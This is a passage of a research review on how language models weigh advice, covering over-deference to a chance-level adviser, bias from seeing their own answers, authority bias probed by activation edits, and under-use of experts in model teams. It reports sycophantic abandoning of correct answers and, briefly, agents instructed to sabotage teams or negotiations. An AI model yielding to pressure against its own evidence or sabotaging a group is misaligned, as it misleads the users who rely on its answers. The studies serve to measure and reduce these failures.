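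### An adviser no better than chance

Yielding to the 50 percent adviser is the clearest error. On a two-option question, such an adviser is no better than a coin toss, and it is as likely to disagree when the model is right as when it is wrong. Its disagreement should therefore not change the model's confidence. Yet when this adviser disagreed, Gemma usually abandoned answers in which it had up to 77 percent confidence.

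Whether the model should yield to the other advisers depends on whether its confidence was accurate. If answers with a measured confidence of 80 percent were right only 60 percent of the time, the model should yield to a 70 percent adviser. A correction like this can't justify yielding to a coin toss, because the model should keep any answer that is more likely right than wrong. Shared errors wouldn't justify it either. If the adviser tended to miss the same questions as the model, they would disagree mostly when the model was right, so disagreement should make the model more confident.

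The threshold of 0.77 is close to Gemma's own accuracy. A model would switch at roughly that point if it ignored the adviser's stated accuracy of 50 percent and treated another model trained on the same data as about as accurate as itself. The match may be a coincidence, and this explanation wouldn't account for why the threshold for a 60 percent adviser was as high as 0.92.

### The effect of seeing its own answer

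When Gemma could see its first answer, it switched in 39.2 percent of cases where the adviser disagreed, compared with 85.0 percent when the answer was hidden. It never switched when the adviser agreed or gave no answer. Seeing its first answer gave Gemma no new information but raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. Psychologists have found a similar *choice-supportive bias* in people, who tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

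Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for the bias. To check whether the model was simply copying the visible answer, they gave it an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, and displayed the wrong choice as its first answer. It changed this answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when they displayed its real one. To check whether text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training, they invented cities and listed their latitudes, so that the prompt contained all the necessary information. The model still changed fewer of its answers when they were visible (17.2 percent) than when they were hidden (33.2 percent). The paper is inconsistent about whether this effect was as large as the original one.

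The bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. The model then changed the answer 33.2 percent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden. The letter shown was the same, so the difference must come from its supposed source. But the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which might have made its answer easier to dismiss.

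When the model could see its first answer, the researchers subtracted the confidence boost this gave and found that contrary advice still moved confidence twice as far as it should have. The two biases push in opposite directions and partly cancel. Gemma 3 12B ended up 9 percentage points too confident in its first answer, and the larger Gemma 3 27B was off by less than one point. With the answer hidden, the 27B model's confidence was 34 points too low. Models can see their earlier answers in an ordinary conversation, so a test in that format could show almost perfect calibration on average despite both biases.

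### Results for other models

The researchers ran the experiment on four more models, with fewer questions. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from OpenAI, received a harder version with latitudes that were closer together, which lowered their accuracy to about 78 percent. The table gives the results for the models that could follow advice. The last two columns compare the change in confidence with the ideal change, where 1 means the two match. They are blank for o1-preview because OpenAI did not provide its logits.

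| Model | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer visible | Effect of contrary advice | Effect of supporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | | |

GPT-4o changed 35.2 percent of its hidden answers without any advice, so part of its 87.9 percent change rate is ordinary inconsistency. The effect of advice is clearer for visible answers, of which it changed only 0.7 percent without advice and 83.8 percent when the adviser disagreed. Seeing its own answer did little to stop it from switching, and its confidence in that answer ended up 25 percentage points too low.

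DeepSeek 7B, a small chat model, did not follow advice at all, so it makes little sense to ask whether it deferred too much. It did little better than chance on latitudes, so the researchers instead asked it which of two numbers was divisible by 8. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2 percent) than when it disagreed (33.7 percent), and the adviser's stated accuracy made no significant difference.

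### Advice outside the latitude task

The adviser was fictitious and always contradicted the model. Whatever its stated accuracy, it was right only when the model's first answer was wrong, which was about a quarter of the time. The results therefore can't show whether deferring would have improved the model's accuracy. The advice was also a single letter, without the explanation a real stronger model would usually provide.

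The biases seem to extend beyond questions about latitude. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-option general-knowledge questions, with separate terms for the visible answer, contrary advice and supporting advice. The same statistical model also predicted Gemma's responses to multiple-choice mathematics problems fairly closely.

More recent work offers a possible explanation for why contrary advice has a larger effect than supporting advice. According to Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, an outside answer both gains support for itself and reduces the influence of what the model previously believed. In terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the suggested answer,

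final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + support from the advice.

Bayes's rule requires *w* to be 1. Kawada and Kellis measured values between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems.

For example, a model that is 80 percent confident has odds of 4 to 1 on its answer. If *w* is 0.5, the odds shrink to their square root, 2 to 1. Suppose the model also overrates a 70 percent adviser, treating its advice as odds of 4.5 to 1 instead of 2.3 to 1. If the adviser agrees, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90 percent, as they should be. If the adviser disagrees, the odds become 2 to 4.5, and confidence falls to 31 percent when it should be 63. The two mistakes cancel when the adviser agrees and compound when it disagrees. The measured weights come from different tasks, so it is uncertain how much of Gemma's behaviour this explains.

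Kawada and Kellis also found that a wrong answer was more persuasive when the model already considered it likely. An adviser that shares a model's errors is therefore especially likely to mislead it. The latitude questions could not show this, because each had only one wrong option.

Models can overreact to contrary advice and still pay too little attention to an adviser's accuracy in other situations. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models a choice between answering a question themselves and using an expert's answer they had not yet seen. When consulting was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 percent should have increased consultation by 42 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

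The models had trouble using the stated accuracy, even though six of the seven could repeat it correctly every time. In a purely numerical version of the task, they chose the better of two actions only 58.5 to 69.0 percent of the time. This rose to between 83.4 and 99.7 percent when the researchers supplied the expected score of each action. Gemma 3 12B responded much more strongly to stated accuracy, but it was a different model and had already seen an answer that contradicted its own, so it isn't clear which difference matters more.

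A program can do the comparison for the model. In another task, from a study by You and colleagues, eight models could either answer trivia questions or pass them to a larger model. A rule that picked the option with the higher expected score earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. The rule did just as well when it used each model's overall accuracy instead of its confidence on the particular question, so the improvement came from weighing accuracy and cost correctly, not from knowing which answers were doubtful.

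### Repeating the experiment on newer models

The models in the DeepMind experiment are now several generations old, and its confidence measurements are hard to repeat on their successors. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude models have never provided token probabilities and that Google's Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro. Even where these probabilities are available, they are a poor measure of confidence for reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering. By the time these models write the answer, its probability is usually close to 100 percent, however uncertain the reasoning was.

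Using a model's stated confidence instead to judge whether it should have switched answers would partly measure its willingness to switch. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that in four non-reasoning models, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer.

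The test with a 50 percent adviser avoids this problem because it needs no confidence figures. A researcher can count how often a model changes its answer without advice and how often it does so when a chance-level adviser disagrees. Any increase is over-deference, and the researcher can measure it without knowing the correct answers.

A newer model may also respond to disagreement by working out the answer again. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical working in 15 percent of its replies when the user offered no opinion. Under four of the six polite forms of disagreement, this rose to between 70 and 91 percent, and most of the replies with working reached the correct answer. When the user claimed to be certain, only 43 percent of replies showed working, and the model switched its answer without any visible check far more often. The latitude task gave the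 model little opportunity for such checks, since it had to reply with a single letter and had nothing to calculate. On questions that a model can work out, a researcher would have to separate answers the model recalculated from answers it merely adopted.

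## Experts known only by a label, alone and in teams

Advice rarely comes with a stated accuracy. More often, a model is told only the kind of source, such as a professor, a specialist or another language model, and has to estimate how often such a source is right. The label is still evidence, because a specialist is probably more reliable than a student and deserves more weight. How much more depends on how accurate each source is, which the label doesn't specify. Without that information, it is hard to say that a model defers too much.

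### How far a title moves an answer

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question appeared once by itself and eight times with an added line giving the answer preferred by a person of one of four ranks, without any reasons. In medicine, the ranks were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. A person of each rank endorsed the right answer in one prompt and a wrong answer in another.

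The effect generally grew with the endorser's rank. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, answered 54.3 percent of one set of medical exam questions correctly without an endorsement. Endorsing a wrong answer lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points if the endorsement came from a first-year student, 3.3 from a third-year student, 9.3 from a chief resident and 35.6 from a physician. A physician's endorsement of the correct answer raised accuracy by 38.1 points.

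Senior sources also made the model surer of its mistakes. Mammen and colleagues measured the entropy of its answer probabilities, which falls as the probability concentrates on one option. Wrong endorsements from the three junior ranks raised the entropy slightly, whereas the physician's lowered it by 0.26. A reasoner that trusts physicians and follows Bayes's rule would also become more certain, so the issue is whether that much trust is justified.

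The model scored about 92 percent when the physician was right and 19 percent when the physician was wrong. If the physician's mistakes fell equally on questions the model found easy and hard, the advice would improve the model's accuracy as long as the physician was right more than roughly 48 percent of the time. With a physician who was right 90 percent of the time, the model would score about 85 percent, less than the 90 percent it would get by copying every answer. So the same behaviour that lowered the model's score by 35.6 points in the experiment might be too little deference to a real physician.

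The experiment is a limited measure of trust. The researchers read each answer from the scores for the option letters, so even the four reasoning models could not reason before answering. On the algebra questions, the models scored only 18 to 36 percent by themselves, and some wrong endorsements improved their accuracy, as when Qwen 2.5 14B gained 18.5 points after a high-school student endorsed a wrong answer. The endorsements must therefore have affected more than the model's trust in the source.

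*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested four models on yes-or-no questions, 300 each on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. The prompt stated that one, three, five or nine others, labelled as friends, domain experts or other language models, had all given the same answer. A random draw decided whether that answer was right.

When nine experts gave a wrong answer, the models gave the same answer to 36.5 percent of the reading questions, 39.0 percent of the reasoning questions and 63.9 percent of the moral ones. When the wrong answer came from nine other language models, the figures were 16.0, 15.5 and 38.7 percent, and friends had about the same effect as the language models. The models got 10 to 12 percent of the reading questions wrong without any advice, so influence does not explain all of these errors.

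In a second experiment, the tested models saw opposite answers from one human and one other language model. They seldom changed their own answer. When they did, they sided with a human labeled an expert in 81 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the type of question, but with a human labeled a friend in only 28 to 40 percent. A stronger model introduced only as another language model would therefore get much less deference than a human expert, however accurate it was.

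Bajaj and Tiganj describe their results as sensitivity to how a source is presented, not as calibrated learning about its reliability. The experts' answers carried no information, but the models had no way to discover this, because each prompt stood alone. Taken at face value, if nine experts agree, each is right 60 percent of the time, and they err independently, the odds in favour of their answer are 1.5⁹, or about 38 to 1. A model that is 90 percent sure of the opposite answer has odds of only 9 to 1, so it should switch. On the reading and reasoning questions, the models usually kept the right answer instead, which is not over-deference. They may have had good reason, since the reading questions came with a passage containing the necessary facts.

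### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

Developers train models not to agree with whatever a user asserts. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested whether deferring to an outside source is the same tendency as deferring to a user. They gave eight models trivia questions and attributed the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure". When the wrong answer was attributed to the verified source, seven of the eight models changed between 45 and 88 percent of the answers they got right without it. Most models followed the source more than the user. OLMo-2, an open model, responded similarly to both, and neither had a measurable effect on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

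The two notes have different speakers, but they also differ in certainty. "Verified" implies that somebody checked the answer, while "pretty sure" expresses some doubt, so it is partly reasonable to give the source more weight. The researchers also tested different wordings of the source note on the five open models, and in all five a hedged suggestion overturned the fewest answers and a verified source the most.

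They then looked for the difference inside the network. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts with the source's wrong answer, subtracted the average for prompts without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a *source direction*, written *v*. They found a *user direction* in the same way. To remove a direction, they replaced each activation *h* with

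h − (h · v)v,

which deletes the part of *h* that lies along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. The table gives the change in how often three models followed the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from source | Wrong answer from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
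| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In these models, removing the user direction left most deference to sources intact. The separation is clearest in GPT-OSS, whereas in OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions are almost parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both are mainly a shared signal that someone has endorsed an answer, with a small part specific to the speaker, but they did not isolate the shared signal.

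A further test supports the distinction. The researchers computed a direction from the difference between source and user prompts, then used it to push the activations for one kind of prompt towards those for the other without changing the text. Pushing source prompts towards the user side closed 55 to 61 percent of the gap in how often the three models followed the two kinds of prompt.

The results for two other models were harder to interpret. In OLMo-2, removing a direction associated with the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did. In Gemma 4, editing the activations had no reliable effect.

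To try to fix this, the researchers removed an authority direction based on both right and wrong endorsements. Qwen3.5 then followed the wrong source on 5.2 percent of trivia questions instead of 42.7 percent, but GPT-OSS only improved from 59.9 to 44.0 percent. They found no loss of accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics, but their tests were small enough to miss a loss of several points. They did not test whether the edited models could still benefit from a source that was right, so a model that ignored every source would have scored perfectly on their measure.

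### Counting repairs and new errors

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, counted how often contrary advice led a model to correct a mistake and how often it led the model to abandon a right answer. Their models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and contracts, each accompanied by an excerpt meant to settle it. The researchers then asked each model to reconsider the same first answer under three conditions: no advice, the opposite answer from an unnamed assistant, and the opposite answer from an assistant described as "specialized" in the subject.

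Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the rate at which the model reverses right answers, and *b* the rate at which it reverses wrong ones. With two options, every reversal of a wrong answer is a repair. The change in accuracy is therefore

(1 − a)b − ah,

which is positive only if b / h is greater than a / (1 − a). A model that starts at 90 percent accuracy has nine right answers to lose for every wrong one it can repair, so it must be nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one.

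OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini initially answered 87 percent of questions correctly. When the specialist disagreed, it reversed 16.9 percent of its correct answers and 28.2 percent of its wrong ones. That is about 14.7 new errors and 3.7 corrections per 100 questions, a net loss of 11 percentage points of accuracy. The table shows the same calculation for all nine models. The last four answered only 250 questions, with differently worded prompts.

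| Model | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
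| GPT-5.6-terra | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

Every model reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but only Claude Opus 4.8 did so by enough to avoid a loss. Its result rests on seven reversals, four of which corrected wrong answers.

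Disagreement itself, rather than the expert label, caused much of the harm. GPT-4o-mini reversed its answers 6.9 points more often with the specialist than with an unnamed assistant, and its accuracy was 5.2 points lower. Claude Sonnet 4 also reversed more answers with the specialist, but its accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed fewer, and its accuracy was 2.4 points higher. In a cleaner comparison, where both kinds of assistant gave the same two-sentence argument, the label increased reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models and by an average of 2.0 points in the four newer ones.

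This design comes closer to testing calibration than counting how often a model follows a wrong source does. A stubborn model does better on such counts than a compliant one, whether or not either can tell good advice from bad. Recording *h* and *b* separately shows both how willing a model is to switch and how well it selects the answers that need changing.

But this specialist, like the adviser in the latitude experiment, always contradicted the model, so with GPT-4o-mini it was right only 13 percent of the time. A real specialist would often agree. If a specialist is right with probability *q* and its errors are independent of the model's, the ratio needed falls to

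a(1 − q) / ((1 − a)q).

At GPT-4o-mini's reversal rates, following the specialist would raise accuracy once *q* exceeded about 80 percent. If the specialist were right 95 percent of the time, the model would defer too little, because it would keep more than 70 percent of the wrong answers that the specialist contradicted. Tang and Lin likewise note that the right response to an expert label depends on how reliable such sources are on the task.

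The models responded to hints about reliability. Grok 4.5 reversed 4.0 percent of its answers when the prompt said that the specialist might be wrong, 8.0 percent when it gave no hint, and 12.0 percent when it said that the specialist had answered similar questions correctly. Four other models showed the same order. These results are limited evidence about deference, however, because the models could check the specialist's answer against the excerpts. Telling three models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change cut their total new errors from 171 to 76, but the instruction helped less when the specialist gave an argument.

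### Teams told who their expert is

In these experiments, the supposed experts were often wrong by design. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which the expert did know more. Four models stated their opinions, discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted.

Three of the tasks came from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival, a crew stranded on the Moon ranks 15 items by their usefulness, and Lost at Sea is a similar exercise set after a yacht fire. In Student Body President, teams rank four candidates, and the information everyone shares suggests the wrong order. The researchers made one member an expert by giving it all the relevant information. The teams combined the small models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini in various ways. The error score was the total number of places items were from their correct positions.

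Teams that were told who the expert was made 82 percent more error than the expert alone on the Moon task, 59 percent more on the sea task and 74 percent more on the election task, even though the prompt explicitly told members to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for specific reasons, and avoid compromising or averaging. Naming the expert made a noticeable difference only on the election task, where teams that had to identify the expert themselves made 99 percent more error than the expert.

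Discussion alone did not cause the errors. When all four members had the expert information, they scored 16.2 on the Moon task, close to the single expert's 15.0. With one expert and three non-experts, the score rose to 25.4. An automated search found a prompt that lowered it to 16.8 by telling members to copy the expert unless they had an exceptional reason not to. In that comparison, the expert alone scored 13.6.

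The second set of tasks had 100 questions from each of five standard tests, and the teams included much stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers named an expert for each question, choosing a member who had the right answer if there was one, and otherwise the member with the best overall score. A team that always copied the named expert would therefore have matched the last column of the table, which gives accuracy in percent.

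| Test | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

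The paper's best-known result is that teams fell short by 6.3 to 41.1 percent. Its abstract and conclusion apply this range to teams that knew who the expert was, but the calculation uses teams that did not know, and compares them with the last column instead of the best single model. For teams that knew the expert, the same calculation gives a shortfall of 3.7 to 24.2 percent. These teams beat their best single member on four of the five tests and came within half a point of that member on the fifth. They still under-deferred, since copying the expert would have done better. But the researchers needed the answer key to choose the expert for each question, so a team in ordinary use could not be told who the expert was in this way.

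Pappu and colleagues attribute the failure on the ranking tasks to compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low in the Moon ranking, and another member suggested a position in the middle. The researchers used a language model to label such moves in 30 transcripts per task. On the Moon and election tasks, teams that compromised more fell further behind the expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), while teams whose members yielded to the expert did better. Teams also did worse when their experts made concessions. The pattern on the sea task was similar but not statistically significant, and correlations can't establish that compromise caused the errors.

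Among teams of two, four and eight, each with a single expert, the shortfall grew with team size on all three ranking tasks, even when members knew who the expert was.

Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. Final rankings became only slightly worse when the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. They suggest that compromise dilutes a saboteur's view as well as an expert's. However, they tested each condition only three times, and no team contained both an expert and a saboteur, so nobody knows whether protecting the expert's influence would also help the saboteur.

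### Explanations for the contrast

Part of the contrast comes from how reliable the expert was in each experiment. GPT-4o-mini, which appears in both kinds of experiment, reversed 18.4 percent of its answers when a specialist contradicted it. That was too many, because the specialist was usually wrong. In the ranking teams, the expert was much better than its teammates, and they followed it too little. A model that gives experts moderate weight regardless of their reliability would defer too much in the first case and too little in the second.

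The discussions also differ from a single piece of advice in ways that could reduce deference. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested several of these differences in *Who Convinced Whom?*, using debates among three copies of the same model (Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B).

Team members can see their own earlier answers, whereas in the experiments on endorsements, friends and verified sources, the prompt contained no previous answer from the model, so it had no stated position to maintain. Batra and colleagues took a model's own response and another's and swapped the authorship labels. Labelling a text as the model's own raised the odds that the model would choose that text's answer by a factor of about 2 to 4, whereas moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. This agrees with the DeepMind finding that models switch less when they can see their first answer.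 Seeing their own answers could explain part of the under-deference in teams, but no one has repeated the team experiment with members' earlier answers hidden.

A weak label is a less likely explanation, because the prompt in the ranking tasks identified the expert by the accuracy of its ranking, and teams still failed to follow the expert. That is the kind of evidence that most influenced the debating models. In the debates, having a strong track record rather than a poor one multiplied the odds of a source's answer by 1.8 to 6.7, while changing the source from an ordinary member of the public to a professor multiplied them by 1.0 to 2.2. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description. Job titles might therefore have little influence in a discussion.

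The expert may also have been outnumbered. When the debates began with two copies against one and ended in agreement, the group settled on the majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time. Picking a member's answer at random would have given 67 percent, so the majority's added influence was modest. None of the copies was an expert, so the test can't show how a majority treats a member who knows more, but the result is consistent with the finding that larger teams did worse.

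Arguments probably matter as well. In Qwen, the reasoning in a message from another copy shifted the answer about twice as much as the conclusion alone. Non-experts in a team can argue against the expert, but in the other studies nobody argued against the single source.

The debates are a reason to be cautious about explanations based on transcripts. When models were about to change their answers after reading messages from others, Batra and colleagues made them answer before writing any reasoning. Qwen had already settled on the new answer in 65 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent when it reconsidered without messages from others. The proposals for compromise in the ranking transcripts may also have come after a decision instead of causing it.

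Two explanations remain conjecture. The first is that compromise does more damage on rankings because a team can place an item halfway between two positions but can't average two multiple-choice answers. The teams came closer to their experts on the multiple-choice tests, but those teams also had stronger models and different prompts. The second, from Pappu and colleagues, is that training models to be agreeable makes them seek consensus. Testing this would require comparing the same models before and after that training, which neither the team study nor the debate study did.

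## Reliance on partners with a track record

A label such as "specialist" doesn't establish a source's accuracy, but a model that has worked with a partner before can judge it by its past successes and failures. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how models use such a record in a game where three copies of a model and a scripted fourth player each knew one part of a four-part password. Checking another player's part cost a coin, submitting a wrong password was fatal, and if nobody submitted one, a random player died. When the scripted player was always right, four of six models made roughly 60 to 85 percent fewer checks than copies of themselves with no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.9 checks per game without memory and 1.3 with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 6.2 to 5.7.

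The timing of failures also mattered. When the scripted player failed in games 1 and 2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 percent of its checks at that player in the games where the player was right. When the failures came in games 1 and 5, the figure was 24 percent. Chen notes that a reasoner who only counted failures would not respond this way. But the study has no optimal policy for comparison, so it can't show whether a model that checked less had cut back too much or too little.

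### Computing the best action

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gives the best policy for 324 invented scenarios in 23 categories, including conflicting advice, plan review and teaching. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions about an imperfect partner. Depending on the scenario, it can rely on the partner, check its work, help it or replace it. The prompt states how the partner behaves and what everything costs, so the best action can be calculated.

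In one scenario, the model must complete three jobs, of types X, Y and X in that order. It can delegate each job to the partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. A failed job costs 4, 8 or 12, and the backup costs 1.8, 2.6 or 3.5. For each type of job, the partner has a 70 percent chance of being in a good state and is otherwise in a bad one. It succeeds 90 percent of the time in the good state and 30 percent in the bad state. After the first job, a software change has a 40 percent chance of redrawing the partner's state for X, with good and bad equally likely.

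If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is in the good state for X rises from 0.70 to 0.875, but the possible software change lowers it to 0.725. The partner then has a 73.5 percent chance of completing the final job, so delegating has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, less than the backup's 3.5. If the partner fails the first job, its chance of completing the final job is 51 percent. Delegating would then have an expected cost of 12 × 0.49 = 5.88, so the model should buy the backup.

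The first decision is harder, because it also determines what the model will know later. Let *h* be the history so far, *a* an action, *c* its immediate cost and *o* the feedback it produces. The expected total cost of an action is

Q(h, a) = E[c | h, a] + Σ P(o | h, a) · V(h, a, o),

where the sum runs over all possible feedback and V is the lowest expected cost of the remaining decisions:

V(h) = the minimum of Q(h, a) over all available actions.

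After the third decision, V is zero. A program can therefore solve the last decision first and work backwards.

In the example, delegating the first job has an expected cost of 1.12. The second job adds 2.24, and the third adds 3.27 on average, since the model will know by then whether to delegate it. The total is 6.63. If the model buys the backup for the first job instead, the three jobs have expected costs of 1.80, 2.24 and 3.50, for a total of 7.54. The third job costs more in this case because the model has learned nothing about the partner and should buy the backup again. Delegating the first job therefore saves 0.91, of which 0.23 comes from what that job reveals about the partner.

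### Results for seven models

For each model, the table gives the share of scenarios in which it made all three decisions optimally, the share of its individual decisions that were optimal, and the average excess cost of its decisions. The excess cost is 0 for the best available action and 100 for the worst.

| Model | All three optimal | Single decisions optimal | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
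| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 99.0% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 93.2% | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 90.1% | 1.19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 91.0% | 2.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 85.0% | 6.68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 80.9% | 7.99 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 81.0% | 5.19 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly perfect, so a current model can do the task. The others made many more errors, some of them serious. Gemini's wrong decisions had an average excess cost of about 55 and Sonnet's about 45, roughly halfway between the best action and the worst.

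Formatting accounts for some of the failures. An answer that the scoring program couldn't read counted as an error and ended the scenario. DeepSeek lost 82 later decisions this way and Qwen lost 98. Each unreadable answer eliminated at most two later decisions, so at least 41 of DeepSeek's 72 failed scenarios and 49 of Qwen's 141 included an unreadable answer. Each model went through each scenario only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

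### Noticing evidence and acting on it

A model can respond to a partner's record and still choose badly, so Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories to test responsiveness and choice quality separately. In most pairs, the histories differ only in what the model has learned about the partner. The model makes one decision for each history, without seeing the other. The best action differs between the histories in 31 pairs and is the same in five. In the example with X and Y jobs, the result of the Y job is not evidence about X, so the model should make the same choice for the final job whether the Y job succeeded or failed.

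One pair concerns a partner working under a default contract. If the partner's first job fails a quality check, the model should switch to a more expensive performance contract, which can get more effort from the partner. If the job passes, the model should keep the default. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and a still more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to be more cautious after a failure than after a pass, but they chose more protection than they needed in both cases.

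Across the seven models, at least one of the two actions was wrong in 28 of 252 pairs, but in 20 of those 28 the model had correctly changed its choice or kept it the same. Sonnet correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 of its pairs, but got both actions right in only 31. Checking only whether the choice changed is a lenient test of whether a model notices evidence, because two different wrong actions count as a correct change.

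*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a stricter test. Five parties negotiated 20 deals in succession. Each deal needed four votes, and one party secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each negotiation, the models rated how much they trusted the others. In the main setting, with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast playing the parties, honest parties gave the saboteur their lowest rating in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments by the fifth negotiation. But when the models received their ratings without instructions on how to use them, they didn't reach significantly more agreements than models with no ratings.

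The researchers then gave Grok the same ratings with instructions for using them when proposing and voting. In a second setting, with fewer hard bargainers, the instructions raised the agreement rate by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the ratings were calculated. Since the ratings were the same, the improvement came from how Grok used them. The instructions alone were not enough, because Grok reached fewer agreements when every rating was fixed at 0.5. In the main setting, the gains were only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance. Gemini showed no measurable gain from the instructions in either setting.

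An earlier paper, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), describes a "knowing-doing gap" in a model that chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The model's written reasoning identified the right option to try next 89 percent of the time, but the model often failed to choose it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the loss from a bad move into two parts, one from acting against one's own beliefs and one from not knowing the true situation. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned before moving through a small maze, the first part fell from 0.467 to 0.268 while the second rose from 0.214 to 0.314. These figures are rough because they depend on an estimate of the model's preferences that predicted fewer than half of its moves in new positions.

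### The value of a check

A check is worth only what it saves in later decisions. If the model would do the same thing whatever the result, the check is worth nothing, even if it leaves the model better informed about its partner. Chu and Huang calculated the benefit of a test before its fee as

benefit = Q(skip) − [Q(test) − fee],

so the model should buy the test only when the benefit exceeds the fee.

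*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) includes a proof that an imperfect check is useful only when the stakes are in a middle range. The paper is about an agent's stored memories, but the argument also applies to a stronger model's answer. Suppose the answer has an 85 percent chance of being right and a check gives the correct verdict 80 percent of the time. A favourable verdict lowers the chance of error from 15 percent to about 4 percent, and an unfavourable one raises it to 41 percent. If withholding the answer causes a loss of 1, the check can change the decision only when using a wrong answer causes a loss between about 2.4 and 23.7. Whatever the verdict, the weaker model should use the answer below that range and withhold it above. If using a wrong answer causes a loss of 10, the check is worth running as long as doing so adds a loss of less than 0.41.

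In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source of counterexamples. The test reduces the expected cost of later decisions by only 0.046, so buying it raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. All seven models except GPT-5.6 Sol bought the test.

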